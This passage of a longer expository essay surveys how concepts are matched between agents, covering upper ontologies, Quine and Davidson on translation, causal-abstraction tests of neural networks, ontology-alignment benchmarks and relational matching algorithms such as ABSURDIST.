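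The skeptic's concession may be enough for matching concepts between agents. Agents who have to predict the same world have a reason to favor similar sets, whether or not those sets are privileged in Sider's sense. Mathematicians have looked for conditions that guarantee common concepts, and experimenters have looked for such concepts in neural networks. Sider's theory would not give these agents a concept of an apple, because Sider expects the most fundamental concepts to come from physics, logic and mathematics. It also does not settle whether a translation between two everyday vocabularies can be correct, a separate problem that Quine and Donald Davidson made famous.

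### Why there are so many upper ontologies

People who need to combine databases can write an upper ontology without waiting for philosophers to agree. This is a vocabulary of very general terms, such as "object", "process" and "part of", and they ask everyone to build their specialized vocabularies on it. Translating directly between every pair of 20 databases with different vocabularies takes 190 mappings, while connecting each database to the upper ontology takes only 20.

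Upper ontologies vary greatly in size. Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to give computers common sense, grew to about 300,000 concepts and three million facts and rules. Basic Formal Ontology, or BFO, has only 35 classes, but more than 700 specialized ontologies build on it, many of them in biology and medicine.

A hub saves the most work if there is only one. An international standard, ISO/IEC 21838-1 (2021), sets requirements for an upper ontology meant to serve as a hub. But Part 2 of the standard describes BFO, Part 4 (2023) describes another upper ontology called TUpper, and a draft of Part 5 (2026) describes the Unified Foundational Ontology (UFO).

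They do not merge partly because they disagree about very basic things. Bailey, Beverley and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Information Exchange Standard and Basic Formal Ontology Design Patterns*, compared BFO with IES4, an ontology that Britain's Ministry of Defence uses to exchange data. BFO divides everything into continuants, such as people and tables, which last through time but have no temporal parts, and occurrents, such as meetings, which do have temporal parts. In IES4, everything that exists in time is a region of space and time. A man is the four-dimensional region that stretches from his birth to his death, and two things that occupy the same region are the same thing. If someone's running and getting warmer fill exactly the same region, they are one event in IES4 but can be two in BFO.

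This makes it hard to translate even the word "person". In one of the team's examples, Bindi works as an investigator for part of her life. In IES4, Bindi the investigator is a temporal part of Bindi. If IES4's persons are equated with BFO's, then Bindi has temporal parts, but persons in BFO are continuants, which cannot have them. Equating the IES4 person with Bindi's history, which BFO counts as a process, avoids the contradiction. But in BFO the role of investigator belongs to Bindi, not to her history. *Consistency Is Not Coherence* (2026) calls BFO's rule that nothing is both a continuant and an occurrent "the whole difficulty" of joining the two ontologies.

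Bailey and colleagues propose translating patterns instead of single terms. The single item for John Doe in IES4 corresponds to five in BFO: the man, his history, the region of space-time that his history fills, and the separate regions of space and of time. They expect this to work well in practice, which gives some support to Hirsch's view. Police can use either ontology to record who investigated whom and when, and no police file could show whether Bindi has temporal parts. A realist can answer that one of the ontologies may still match the structure of the world better, but the police have no practical reason to find out which.

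Upper ontologies also serve different aims. Guarino (2017), in *BFO and DOLCE*, recalls that BFO and DOLCE, which Guarino helped develop, both began around 2001. BFO's developers want it to represent reality itself, so they hope that the vocabulary they agree on will also match the world's own divisions. DOLCE is meant to capture the distinctions people make when they talk, whether or not they are scientifically accurate. For example, DOLCE treats a house and the bricks that constitute it as two different things, and Guarino could not find an analysis of this relationship in BFO. The two groups agreed several times that aligning their ontologies would be useful, but never started the work. The ontologies have converged a little anyway. Both now treat a rose's color as something that belongs to that rose alone and remains the same thing when it changes from red to brown.

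The work of switching probably keeps upper ontologies separate as much as philosophical differences do. *A Multi-Level Architecture for Reusable Materials Ontologies* (2026) explains why the developers of a ceramics ontology that already builds on BFO did not adopt UFO as well. They would have had to reclassify everything they had, with no demonstrated benefit. They also rejected the rival EMMO, because using even a small part of it would have meant importing a core of more than 700 classes. Every project that builds on one upper ontology adds to the work of moving to another.

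Even with unlimited money, an exact merger might be impossible. IES4 includes merely possible things, such as a meteor that could have wiped out life on Earth in 2012 but never came. BFO includes only actual things. Bailey and colleagues leave open whether everything in one ontology has a counterpart in the other.

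## Whether a translation between conceptual schemes can be right or wrong

BFO and IES4 may have no exact translation, but some very different ways of thinking do. In one game, two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, with no repeats, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. The other game is tic-tac-toe. Players of the first game think about sums and players of the second think about lines, yet this square turns each game into the other:

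| 2 | 7 | 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other set of three different numbers from 1 to 9 does. Picking 2 is therefore the same move as marking the top left corner, so someone who knows only about sums could play against someone who knows only about lines.

Rotating or reflecting the square gives seven more dictionaries that work equally well. Half a turn, for example, replaces each number *n* with 10 − *n*, so three numbers that add up to 15 become three that add up to 30 − 15 = 15. Of the 362,880 ways to pair nine numbers with nine cells, exactly eight turn winning sums into winning lines. There is no right answer to whether 2 is the top left corner or the top right, because the choice makes no difference in either game. Extra rules could change that. If number players may not open with 2, and tic-tac-toe players may not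 open in the top left corner, only the two dictionaries that pair 2 with the top left corner still work.

The other 362,872 pairings are wrong only because "line" has a fixed meaning. Any one of them would also be a perfect translation if "line" meant any three cells that it pairs with numbers adding up to 15. Much of the philosophical dispute about translation is about how many words one may reinterpret at once.

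### Quine's rabbits

W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) and "Ontological Relativity" (1968) that a human language has no single correct translation. He imagined a linguist among people whose language is unknown. A rabbit runs past and somebody says "gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", and tests the guess by pointing at things and asking "Gavagai?" The speaker says yes to every rabbit and no to an owl. But wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, so the translation "undetached rabbit part" would have passed the same tests.

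As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, Quine did not merely mean that the linguist can't find out which translation is right. The argument has three premises:

1. The only facts that could make a translation right are facts about which sentences people would accept or reject in which observable circumstances.
2. Incompatible translations fit all of those facts.
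3. If all the relevant facts leave a question open, it has no answer.

It follows that there is no fact about what "gavagai" refers to, or about what "rabbit" refers to when an English speaker uses it.

The obvious objection to the second premise is that the linguist could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes would seem to show that "gavagai" doesn't mean "rabbit part". Quine replied that the linguist must first translate "is the same as", and that the expression might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen the objection. Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard answered that a linguist can always keep the "rabbit part" translation by adjusting the translations of other words, although each adjustment makes the dictionary odder. This is the same method as redefining "line". The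 second premise is true if oddness doesn't count against a dictionary.

The first premise is more vulnerable. Quine thought that only physical facts could settle what people mean, and took the relevant ones to be facts about behavior. But brains are physical too. If a speaker's brain kept track of whole animals and had no separate way of representing their stages, that would surely bear on what "gavagai" means. Simon Blackburn, John Searle and Hans-Johann Glock also object that Quine's view absurdly implies that people have no special knowledge of whether they themselves mean rabbits or rabbit parts.

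Noam Chomsky objected that inconclusive evidence doesn't show that there is no fact of the matter. Every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, and nobody concludes from this that there are no trees or tables. Quine replied with a second argument. Suppose two linguists accept the same complete theory of nature. One attributes this theory to the native speaker, and the other attributes a rival theory that predicts the same observations. The physics they share doesn't settle who is right, so the question remains open even given, in Quine's words, "the whole truth about nature". Robert Kirk objected that this argument works only if correct translation requires nothing more than matching up reports of observations. His objection looks right, so the second argument needs the first premise as much as the first argument does.

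Donald Davidson, who had been Quine's student, accepted that several translations can fit but did not conclude that meaning is unreal. A day can be 20 degrees in Celsius and 68 in Fahrenheit, and there is still a fact about how warm it is. The comparison suits the eight dictionaries very well, but it suits the rabbits less well because the two scales describe the same property and a formula connects them, whereas a rabbit and its ear are different things.

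### Davidson and Kuhn on untranslatable schemes

One worry is that there are too many possible translations between two conceptual schemes, and another is that there are none. Davidson argued in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) that it makes no sense to suppose that somebody has a set of concepts we could never translate into our own.

People who believe in such schemes tend to say that a scheme organizes the world, or that it fits experience. Davidson replied that organizing requires separate things to organize. One can tidy a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, but a language that sorts shoes and shirts is one that we can begin to translate. As for fitting experience, Davidson thought that this adds nothing to being true. An alien scheme would then have to be largely true but untranslatable. According to the logician Alfred Tarski, however, an adequate theory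 of truth for German has to yield statements such as

"Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white,

and the second half of that statement translates the first. Davidson concluded that we don't understand what truth in a language would be apart from translation.

Davidson had a separate argument about schemes that are only partly untranslatable. Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail by and admires the "yawl". Both boats have two masts, but the smaller one stands in a different place on each. Either the friend has misjudged the position of the mast or uses "yawl" for what we call a ketch. To decide, we have to assume the friend is right about most other things. Davidson thought no clear line separates having different concepts from having the same concepts and different beliefs.

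Thomas Nagel objected in 1986 that this makes what exists depend too much on what we can understand. People whose minds never developed past the age of nine could not translate much of what adults say, but they would be wrong to conclude that there was nothing to translate.

The historian Thomas Kuhn, one of Davidson's targets, claimed in 1962 that scientific theories from before and after a revolution can be incommensurable, meaning that no common language exists into which both can be translated without loss. Davidson pointed out that Kuhn described the old theories in modern English. In 1983 Kuhn answered that Davidson had confused translating a language with learning it. Eighteenth-century chemists held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. They used "dephlogisticated air" sometimes for oxygen and sometimes for ordinary air with extra oxygen, so no single modern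 term can replace the phrase everywhere. A historian can still learn to use it, much as a child learns a first language, and then teach it to readers. Most of the old chemists' words, such as those for flasks and weights, translate without trouble.

After Kuhn's reply, Davidson still has a good argument against total failure of translation, but a poor one against local failures. Even the argument against total failure assumes that language is the only evidence of a conceptual scheme. We can find internal states that control the behavior of an animal or a neural network without first putting those states into words.

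### Permuting what words refer to

Suppose a world contains only a rabbit called Flopsy, an owl and a stone, and only the rabbit is furry. "Flopsy is furry" is true because the thing that "Flopsy" refers to is among the things that "furry" applies to. Now shift every reference along by one, from rabbit to owl, from owl to stone and from stone to rabbit. "Flopsy" refers to the owl and "furry" applies only to the owl, so the sentence is still true. If π is any such reshuffling, *a* is an object and F is the set of things to which a word applies, then

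*a* is in F if and only if π(*a*) is in π(F).

No sentence of this simple kind changes from true to false, and the same method works for longer sentences and for words for relations. With *n* objects there are *n*! ways to assign the references, which is six for three objects and more than three million for ten.

Hilary Putnam used this kind of argument from 1977 on against the view that our words refer to objects that exist independently of our minds. Quine and Davidson also had a version of it. Nimtz (2005), in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, notes that they need a further premise, that only people's use of language, understood as behavior, determines what words refer to. The reshuffling itself proves only that the truth of whole sentences does not determine what the words in them refer to.

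One might answer that "Flopsy" refers to the rabbit because the rabbit causes people to say "Flopsy". Putnam replied that "causes" is just another word, whose reference can be reshuffled too. David Lewis granted that a theory saying "words refer to their causes" is more words, but argued that if there is a real constraint on reference, it holds whether or not anyone states it. He proposed that, among the candidates that fit people's use of a word, the word refers to the most natural one. A natural class is one whose members really resemble one another, as all electrons do.

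In the two games, this favors straight lines over arbitrary sets of three cells, which removes the 362,872 bad dictionaries and leaves the eight good ones. It also removes the scheme on which "Flopsy" refers to an owl, if the reshuffled categories are less natural than the originals. It may not do much to settle whether a word refers to rabbits or to their stages. In 1974, before proposing that naturalness helps determine what words refer to, Lewis was willing to leave that choice open. But he denied that two interpretations could differ *radically* while satisfying every proper constraint, such as being simple and attributing beliefs and desires that make sense of what the speaker does. If someone found two that did, Lewis said, this would show that we had not yet found all the constraints. This position is hard to refute, because every counterexample becomes a reason to add a constraint.

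### Matching a neural network to an algorithm

Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a speaker. Nobody knows that much about a person, but researchers have almost unlimited access to artificial neural networks, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Researchers can record and change anything inside a network, so they can test translations in a way that Quine's linguist could not.

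The test comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which is about whether a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system at a high level. Suppose the algorithm adds three numbers by adding the first two and then the third. In an example from Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, the inputs 1, 3 and 5 give an intermediate sum of 4 and an answer of 9, while the inputs 4, 5 and 6 give an intermediate sum of 9. Replacing the 4 in the first calculation with this 9 changes the answer to 9 + 5 = 14. To test whether a certain part of a network holds the intermediate sum, we can run the network on both sets of inputs and copy that part's activity from the second run into the first. If the network then outputs 14, this is evidence that the part does hold the intermediate sum.

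Networks usually spread such a quantity over many neurons. Researchers therefore apply an invertible function φ, the alignment map, to the network's activity, aiming to give the quantity its own coordinates. They swap those coordinates between runs, undo φ, and let the network finish its computation. Their score is the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm would.

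Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if φ may be as complicated as one likes. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as texts do.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer of the network, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
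- The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the steps of the algorithm in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer for every input.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task matches the network perfectly under some alignment map. Because the activity identifies the input, φ can compute the value of the algorithm's intermediate step and write it into one coordinate, while keeping the other information in the spare coordinates. After a swap, undoing φ only has to produce some activity that leads to the answer the algorithm requires, and the third assumption guarantees that such activity exists. The algorithm is then in the map rather than the network, as with the redefinition of "line".

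The experiments used maps that a computer could learn. One small network received four items and had to say whether the first two were equal if and only if the last two were. With linear maps, algorithms that compare the items in pairs matched the network's first layers much better than its third. Earlier researchers had taken this difference as a clue to how the network works. With a more powerful map, the difference disappeared and the match was nearly perfect in every layer. Even when the network's weights were still random, the match score exceeded 80%. One algorithm, which starts by copying the first item, never scored much above 50%, and the team attributes this to their map not being powerful enough.

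They also tried language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, where the correct next word is "Juana". The two smallest models never learned to do this. Yet powerful maps matched an algorithm for the task to models of every size, and did so perfectly for untrained models with random weights. Such models do not meet the theorem's fifth assumption, so the problem arises in practice in more cases than the theorem covers.

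### Limits that separate good translations from bad ones

Restricting the map to simple functions helps. For the model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, and even before training began. Linear maps scored close to perfectly only once training was complete, and their scores roughly followed the model's success at the task. A map that does as well on a random network as on a trained one can't reveal what the training achieved, so running it on both is a useful check. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to take the result as support for linear maps, but admitted they could not justify this formally.

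A simple translation can still be wrong. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a neuron to a language model that registers whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, but whose output nothing later in the model uses. The model also has a direction of activity that makes the next verb singular or plural. A linear map can treat the diagonal between the two as a single coordinate. Replacing that coordinate's value in a sentence about a man with its value from a sentence about a woman then changes "is" to "are", as if the model followed a rule that women take plural verbs. The paper proves that an invertible linear map like this exists whenever one direction separates two groups of inputs, another controls the output, and each group is compact enough. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough.

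They found a more worrying case in Llama 3.1, a language model with eight billion parameters that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. Researchers had suggested that the model might carry a one when adding 27 and 64, as schoolchildren do. A linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation seemed to confirm this. Replacing the supposed carry with the one from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, changed the answer from 91 to 81. But when the team deleted the two coordinates that held the supposed carry, the model still got 98.8% of sums right. They could also use the same signal to change answers by amounts other than ten. So the coordinates could control the answer, but the model hardly seemed to rely on them. This does not quite prove that it normally adds without them, since networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

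So a translation should capture what the system uses, not just what an outsider can use to change its behavior. We can check this by deleting parts of the system or by testing the translation on new cases. In the experiment with Juana and Kristi, Sutter's team found that a map trained on one set of names failed on another, which suggests that the map had memorized names rather than captured a rule in the model.

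Geiger and colleagues accept that, if any map is allowed, practically every network implements every algorithm. They compare the theorem to older arguments by Putnam and Searle that almost any physical object could count as running almost any program. But they deny that all these descriptions explain equally well, and their main argument is that a good description helps predict new cases. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match in the same way that two faces do (both pairs the same, or both different). If the child really compares each pair and then compares the results, the child should have no difficulty when arrows replace the faces. A contrived description would give no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments in which algorithms located with linear maps helped predict how a model would behave on altered tasks. They also think the contrived maps are nearly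 impossible to learn, but that seems to be true only for the algorithm that copies the first item.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends further limits: using a separate group of low-level variables for each high-level one, penalizing maps that assume away real causal influences, and changing several variables at once. According to the paper, this reduces contrived maps but doesn't eliminate them. A harder task may help when comparing two networks. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that, when the task is hard enough, a loose match between two neighboring layers of the networks forces their individual units to match, apart from differences of scale.

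*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) takes the skeptical side, arguing that any claim about what a physical system computes depends on how an observer divides the system into states, draws its boundaries and interprets it, and that the physical facts alone never settle these choices. People do have to choose which maps to allow, but once they have ruled out maps that fail on new names, they do not decide whether a particular map fails.

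Some freedom in translation will remain, but it can be harmless. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a claim about what a network represents should state which changes count as mere redescription. The angle between two directions can be a fact about the representation if only rotations count, but not if arbitrary stretching does too. In some parts of a language model, one can stretch the activity and adjust the weights to compensate without changing any output, so angles measured there are not facts about the function the model computes. For the two games, the harmless redescriptions are the rotations and reflections of the square.

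Translations that each work on their own can fail when mixed. If 2 and 6 stay in the top corners but 7 takes its position from the square turned upside down, the winning sum 2 + 7 + 6 becomes the two top corners and the middle of the bottom row, which is not a line. Likewise, a linguist who translates "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" must also reinterpret the words for counting. Otherwise, when asked to show two gavagais, the linguist may point to the ears of a single rabbit.

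## How two sets of concepts are matched

Someone matching two sets of concepts, such as an engineer merging two hospitals' databases, can compare the concepts' names and definitions. They can also ignore the names and compare how the concepts within each set relate to one another, which is how a person might recognize tic-tac-toe in a game about numbers. Engineers have mostly used names. Psychologists and machine learning researchers have found that relations alone are sometimes enough, especially when the sets are large.

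### Matching by name

An ontology-matching program takes in two ontologies, which are formal documents with labels, definitions and a hierarchy of classes. It returns a list of matches. Each entry names one item from each document, states how the two are related (usually that they are equivalent) and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. Researchers compare this list with one drawn up by experts. Precision P is the share of the program's matches that are right, recall R is the share of the right matches that the program finds, and the F-measure combines the two:

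F = 2PR / (P + R).

The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has compared programs in this way since 2004. In one long-standing task, the programs match 2,744 classes of mouse anatomy with 3,304 classes of human anatomy, about nine million possible pairs. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) reports that pairing identical labels has a precision of 99.7% and a recall of 62%, for an F-measure of 0.77. The best program, Matcha, scored 0.94. It found 82% of the matches whose labels differ. Some of these take medical knowledge to spot, according to OAEI's *Anatomy* (2026).

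Scores are much lower on most other tasks. The table shows the best 2025 result on several of them, averaged where a task has several parts.

| Task | Best program | F-measure |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse and human anatomy | Matcha | 0.94 |
| Recycling, materials and bioproducts | LogMap | 0.65 |
| Organizing conferences | ALIN | 0.65 |
| Archaeology and other humanities subjects | Matcha | 0.64 |
| Organizing conferences, in different languages | LSMatch-Multilingual | 0.44 |
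| Finding relations such as "is a kind of" as well as equivalence | LogMap-Bio | 0.19 |

Names can mislead as well as help. In the recycling task, every program wrongly matched some classes because their names shared a word. All of Matcha's most confident matches in that task were wrong. Some concepts have no single counterpart in the other ontology. If one ontology has a class of accepted papers and another has only papers and decisions, the right match is "paper with a decision of acceptance". Only one program searched for such compound matches in the standard conference ontologies, and it got none right.

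Language models have improved matching on some tasks but not others. *LogMap Family welcomes LogMapLLM in the OAEI 2025* (Jiménez-Ruiz, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025) describes LogMapLLM, a version of LogMap that uses a language model only to check uncertain matches. On the anatomy task, it scored 0.90 to LogMap's 0.88. Its precision was higher and its recall slightly lower, so the model seems to have helped mainly by rejecting bad matches. *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (2026) presents this approach as a substitute for human checking, which is expensive for large ontologies, and reports that it came in the top two overall on the biomedical tasks. Agent-OM (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, 2025, *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025*) relies more heavily on language models. It scored higher than LogMapLLM on anatomy, at 0.92, but much lower on a task about tumors, at 0.21 to LogMapLLM's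 0.78. It was also the only program to find any matches between French and Italian archaeological terms. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues conclude that existing methods have reached a plateau.

The experts' list is open to dispute. For the conference ontologies, the organizers also asked a group of people about each match on the list and recorded what share agreed with it. When the organizers counted as correct only the matches that at least half the group accepted, ALIN's recall rose from 70% to 81%. Some of the matches ALIN had missed were therefore ones that most of the group did not accept either.

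### Common vocabularies and mediators

A common vocabulary saves work in the same way as an upper ontology. With one, *n* ontologies need only *n* translators, whereas translating directly between every pair takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

The drawback of a common vocabulary is that every message goes through two translations. If each translation preserves the meaning of 90% of terms, and their mistakes are unrelated, only about 81% of terms keep their meaning through both. A distinction that the common vocabulary lacks is lost even if both agents make it.

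Campbell, Chalupsky and Shapiro (1995), in *Ontological Mediation*, add that a standard leaves out software written before it existed. They propose instead a mediator, a program between two agents that works out what they mean as needed. When one agent uses an unfamiliar word, the mediator asks what kind of thing the word refers to and what parts that thing has. It then suggests words from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and asks whether any of them fits. Early trials were discouraging because people almost had to know beforehand where the word belonged to keep the questions on the right track.

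The mediator's choice of starting concept also matters. The most general categories of Cyc, the common-sense database, had little obvious overlap with those of Penman, a program for generating English. Two agents that start by discussing what a "thing" is may therefore fail to agree, although they could agree about apples. Campbell and colleagues recommend starting from any concept the agents share and searching outward.

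They also argue that translations need not be exact. They adopt Lehmann and Cohn's proposal that a concept is like an egg, with a yolk of core examples surrounded by doubtful ones. Two agents can communicate if they agree on the yolk. This fits Labov's finding about cups and bowls.

Agents can build a shared vocabulary without humans supplying the words. In Luc Steels's "Talking Heads" experiment, which began in 1999, pairs of software agents looked through cameras at colored shapes on a board. One agent named a shape and the other guessed which one it meant. Both then strengthened or weakened their links between words and concepts, depending on whether the guess was right. Common words emerged, but two agents could use the same word for different concepts, such as "on the left" and "red", as long as the red shape was on the left.

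### Matching by relations

In one OAEI task, the items to be matched are medical facts without labels, such as that codeine does not work in patients with a certain version of a gene. A program can recognize a fact only by the drugs, genes and effects that the fact connects. In 2025, the organizers tried eight programs on the task, and none matched any facts at full scale. Three crashed, and Matcha ran out of memory, although it could match facts in tiny samples. The four versions of LogMap worked only when the organizers added labels. Changing what a fact was connected to then did not change their results, so they had apparently been using the labels alone. OAEI (2026) includes the task again.

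Relations can nevertheless carry a lot of information. In 1991, Lenat and Feigenbaum claimed that if someone replaced every name in a database the size of Cyc with G001, G002 and so on, people could use their knowledge of the world to work out the original names. They thought this would get easier as the database grew. The single statement that nothing is both P and R could be about almost anything, but a million statements about G001 and the symbols related to it would leave far fewer possibilities.

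A small example requires only the distances between concepts, with similar concepts close together. Suppose agent A has three concepts, *a*, *b* and *c*, and agent B has three others, *x*, *y* and *z*.

| A's distances | B's distances |
|---|---|
| *ab* = 2 | *xz* = 2 |
| *ac* = 5 | *yz* = 5 |
| *bc* = 6 | *xy* = 6 |

A's concept *a* is at distances 2 and 5 from A's other concepts, and *z* is at the same distances from B's other concepts, so *a* matches *z*. Likewise, *b* matches *x* and *c* matches *y*.

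There are six ways to match three concepts with three others. To score a match, we can square the difference between each distance in A and the matching distance in B, then add up the squares. The correct match scores 0, and the others score 2, 18, 26, 26 and 32. The match that scores 2 swaps the partners of *a* and *b*, which are almost equally far from *c*. If we had mismeasured *ac* as 6 and *bc* as 5, that match would have scored 0.

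Now suppose that *ac*, *bc*, *xy* and *yz* are all 5. Then *c* still matches *y*, but *a* can match either *x* or *z*, and both matches fit the distances perfectly. More precise measurements of these distances would not help. The two agents would need another concept that is closer to *a* than to *b*, or outside evidence, such as seeing both agents react to the same object.

### The ABSURDIST algorithm

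Checking every possible match quickly becomes impractical as the sets grow, because two sets of ten concepts can be matched one-to-one in 3,628,800 ways. The algorithm in Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, instead adjusts the strength of every possible pair at once. It is called ABSURDIST, which stands for "Aligning Between Systems Using Relations Derived Inside Systems for Translation".

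Every possible pair, such as *a* with *z*, has a strength C between 0 and 1, which starts near 0.5. On each round, the algorithm calculates

N = αE + βR − χI.

E is any outside evidence for the pair, R is the support the pair gets from relations, and I is the competition from other pairs that include *a* or *z*. The weights α, β and χ add up to 1. If N is positive, C rises by N(1 − C). If N is negative, C falls by |N|C.

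Most of the work is done by R. To find it for *a* and *z*, the algorithm compares each distance from *a* with each distance from *z*. Two distances that differ by *d* have a similarity of e^(−*d*), which is 1 when they are equal and about 0.05 when they differ by 3. The distances from *a* are 2 and 5, and so are those from *z*, so the four comparisons give 1, 0.05, 0.05 and 1. The algorithm multiplies each of these by the current strength of the pair at the far end, adds them up, and divides by one less than the number of concepts in the smaller system. On the first round, this gives

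R = 0.5 × (1 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 1) / 2 ≈ 0.52.

The same calculation gives only 0.36 for matching *a* with *x* and for matching *a* with *y*, so *z* is already the strongest match for *a*. As the match between *b* and *x* grows stronger relative to its rivals, the equality of *ab* and *xz* adds more support for matching *a* with *z*. Good matches strengthen each other in this way, while their rivals weaken and disappear.

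Goldstone and Rogosky tested the algorithm by having it match randomly placed points in a plane to a copy of those points with a little noise added to their positions. With 0.3% noise, the algorithm matched every point correctly in fewer than half of the trials with three points, but in 74% of those with five and 92% of those with fifteen. A larger system has more possible wrong matches, but each point also has a more distinctive set of distances to the others.

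The algorithm could also find a group of three points among seven. When each system had one point with no counterpart in the other, it left those two unmatched. In one arrangement, two points had the same four distances to the other points, and the algorithm distinguished them using the distances among those other points.

Outside evidence and relations helped each other. With fifteen points and 0.6% noise, the algorithm matched 31% of the points correctly. Giving it one correct match at the start raised this by far more than 4.6 percentage points, the most the hint could have added by helping only that pair. Relations alone worked better than outside evidence alone (here, how close a point was to its possible counterpart), and an equal mixture of the two worked best.

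These tests were easy in one respect, because the second system was a copy of the first and a correct match always existed. Even so, 0.6% noise cut the chance of a complete match for fifteen points to 17%, and people's concepts surely differ by more than that. *A graph matching algorithm and its application to conceptual system translation* (Feng, Goldstone and Menkov, 2005) extended the method to systems with several kinds of relation, including directed ones such as "eats". Such relations can distinguish concepts that distances alone cannot. If *a* eats *b* but *b* does not eat *a*, swapping them in the match would reverse the relation.

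### Gromov-Wasserstein matching and shared anchors

The scores of 0, 2, 18 and so on in the small example are close to what Gromov-Wasserstein matching uses. This method comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one arrangement to another at the lowest cost. Each concept in A has a certain weight, say 1/3 for each of three concepts, and so does each concept in B. A transport plan T states how much of the weight of A's concept *i* goes to B's concept *j*. The method looks for the plan that minimizes

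Σ (*d*_A(*i*, *k*) − *d*_B(*j*, *l*))² T_*ij* T_*kl*,

where the sum runs over all *i* and *k* in A and all *j* and *l* in B. A plan is costly if it sends two concepts that are close together in A to two that are far apart in B. The correct match in the small example costs 0. The one that swaps the partners of *a* and *b* costs 4/9, because the sum counts each pair in both directions and each 1/3 appears twice.

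A plan can divide a concept's weight among several others. Russian, for example, has separate basic words for light and dark blue, so the weight of the English "blue" should be split between them. The main difficulty is finding the best plan. Algorithms can get stuck on one that no small change improves, so researchers usually run them many times from different starting plans and keep the best result.

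Matching is much easier if some matches are already known. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (Moschella et al., 2023) uses a set of inputs that two neural networks have both processed, called anchors, and describes every other input by its similarity to each anchor. For example, the two networks' encodings of a horse, a zebra and a teapot differ by a quarter turn. If the horse and the teapot are the anchors, the zebra is described by its cosine similarity to each of them, which is (0.96, 0.26) in both networks even though the zebra's vectors differ.

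Moschella and colleagues used this method to join the first half of one network to the second half of another without further training. It is exact only if the two spaces differ by a rotation, a reflection or a change of scale. Stretching one of the spaces in a single direction would change the angles to the anchors.

Cannistraci and colleagues (2023) later reduced the number of anchors needed by starting with a few known ones and discovering more. Maiorca and colleagues (2023) used anchors to calculate a direct map from one space to the other, so that neither network has to work with the new descriptions. More recent methods translate between text embeddings without any paired examples.

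### Words, pictures and sounds

ABSURDIST's test systems were artificial. Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, asked whether the concepts in real texts, pictures and sounds have similar enough relations for a learner to match them. They built one set of embeddings from a large collection of web pages, one from labeled images and one from labeled sounds. In each set, concepts that tend to occur together, such as rabbits and grass, have similar embeddings.

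Roads and Love then tested many ways of mapping the concepts in one set to those in another, sampling up to 10,000 mappings for each possible number of mistakes. They scored each mapping by how well the similarities between concepts in one set correlated with those in the other, without looking at whether the matches were right. The correlation between this score and the proportion of correct matches was 0.99 for text and images, and 0.92 when either was paired with sounds.

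As with ABSURDIST, the number of concepts mattered a great deal. For text and images, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.16 with ten concepts, 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. Adding sounds as a third system helped most when there were few concepts, as did choosing words that children learn early. This may partly explain why children can learn those words with so little instruction.

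The score falls more for large errors than for small ones. Swapping two concepts from different groups, such as a pear and a violin, lowered it by 1.31% on average, while swapping two from the same group, such as a pear and an apple, lowered it by 0.16%. Some wrong mappings scored higher than the right one. A learner who relied on relations alone would probably match fruits with fruits but might well mistake a pear for an apple.

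The experiment shows that the information needed to match the concepts exists, but not that a learner could find the match. Roads and Love knew the correct mapping and sampled mappings at every level of accuracy. A child or a machine would have to search among all the possible mappings, and for 300 concepts their number has more than 600 digits. People had also labeled the images and sounds, so some of the agreement with text may come from the labelers' concepts rather than from the things themselves. However, the team also analyzed embeddings made from pixels alone.

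*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews later experiments that took up both problems. Aho and colleagues gave a simulated learner some known pairs of words and images, then showed it two new words and two new images. By comparing how similar each was to the known concepts, the learner paired them correctly about 80% of the time with 21 known concepts and about 90% with 83, compared with 50% for guessing. Schnaus and colleagues used no known pairs to match a vision model's representations of ten kinds of object with a language model's representations of their names. When they checked every possible way of matching the two sets, the best one was sometimes entirely right. A more practical method that avoids checking them all got 51% of pictures right on a standard test with ten categories, compared with 10% for guessing.

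### Colors and the inverted spectrum

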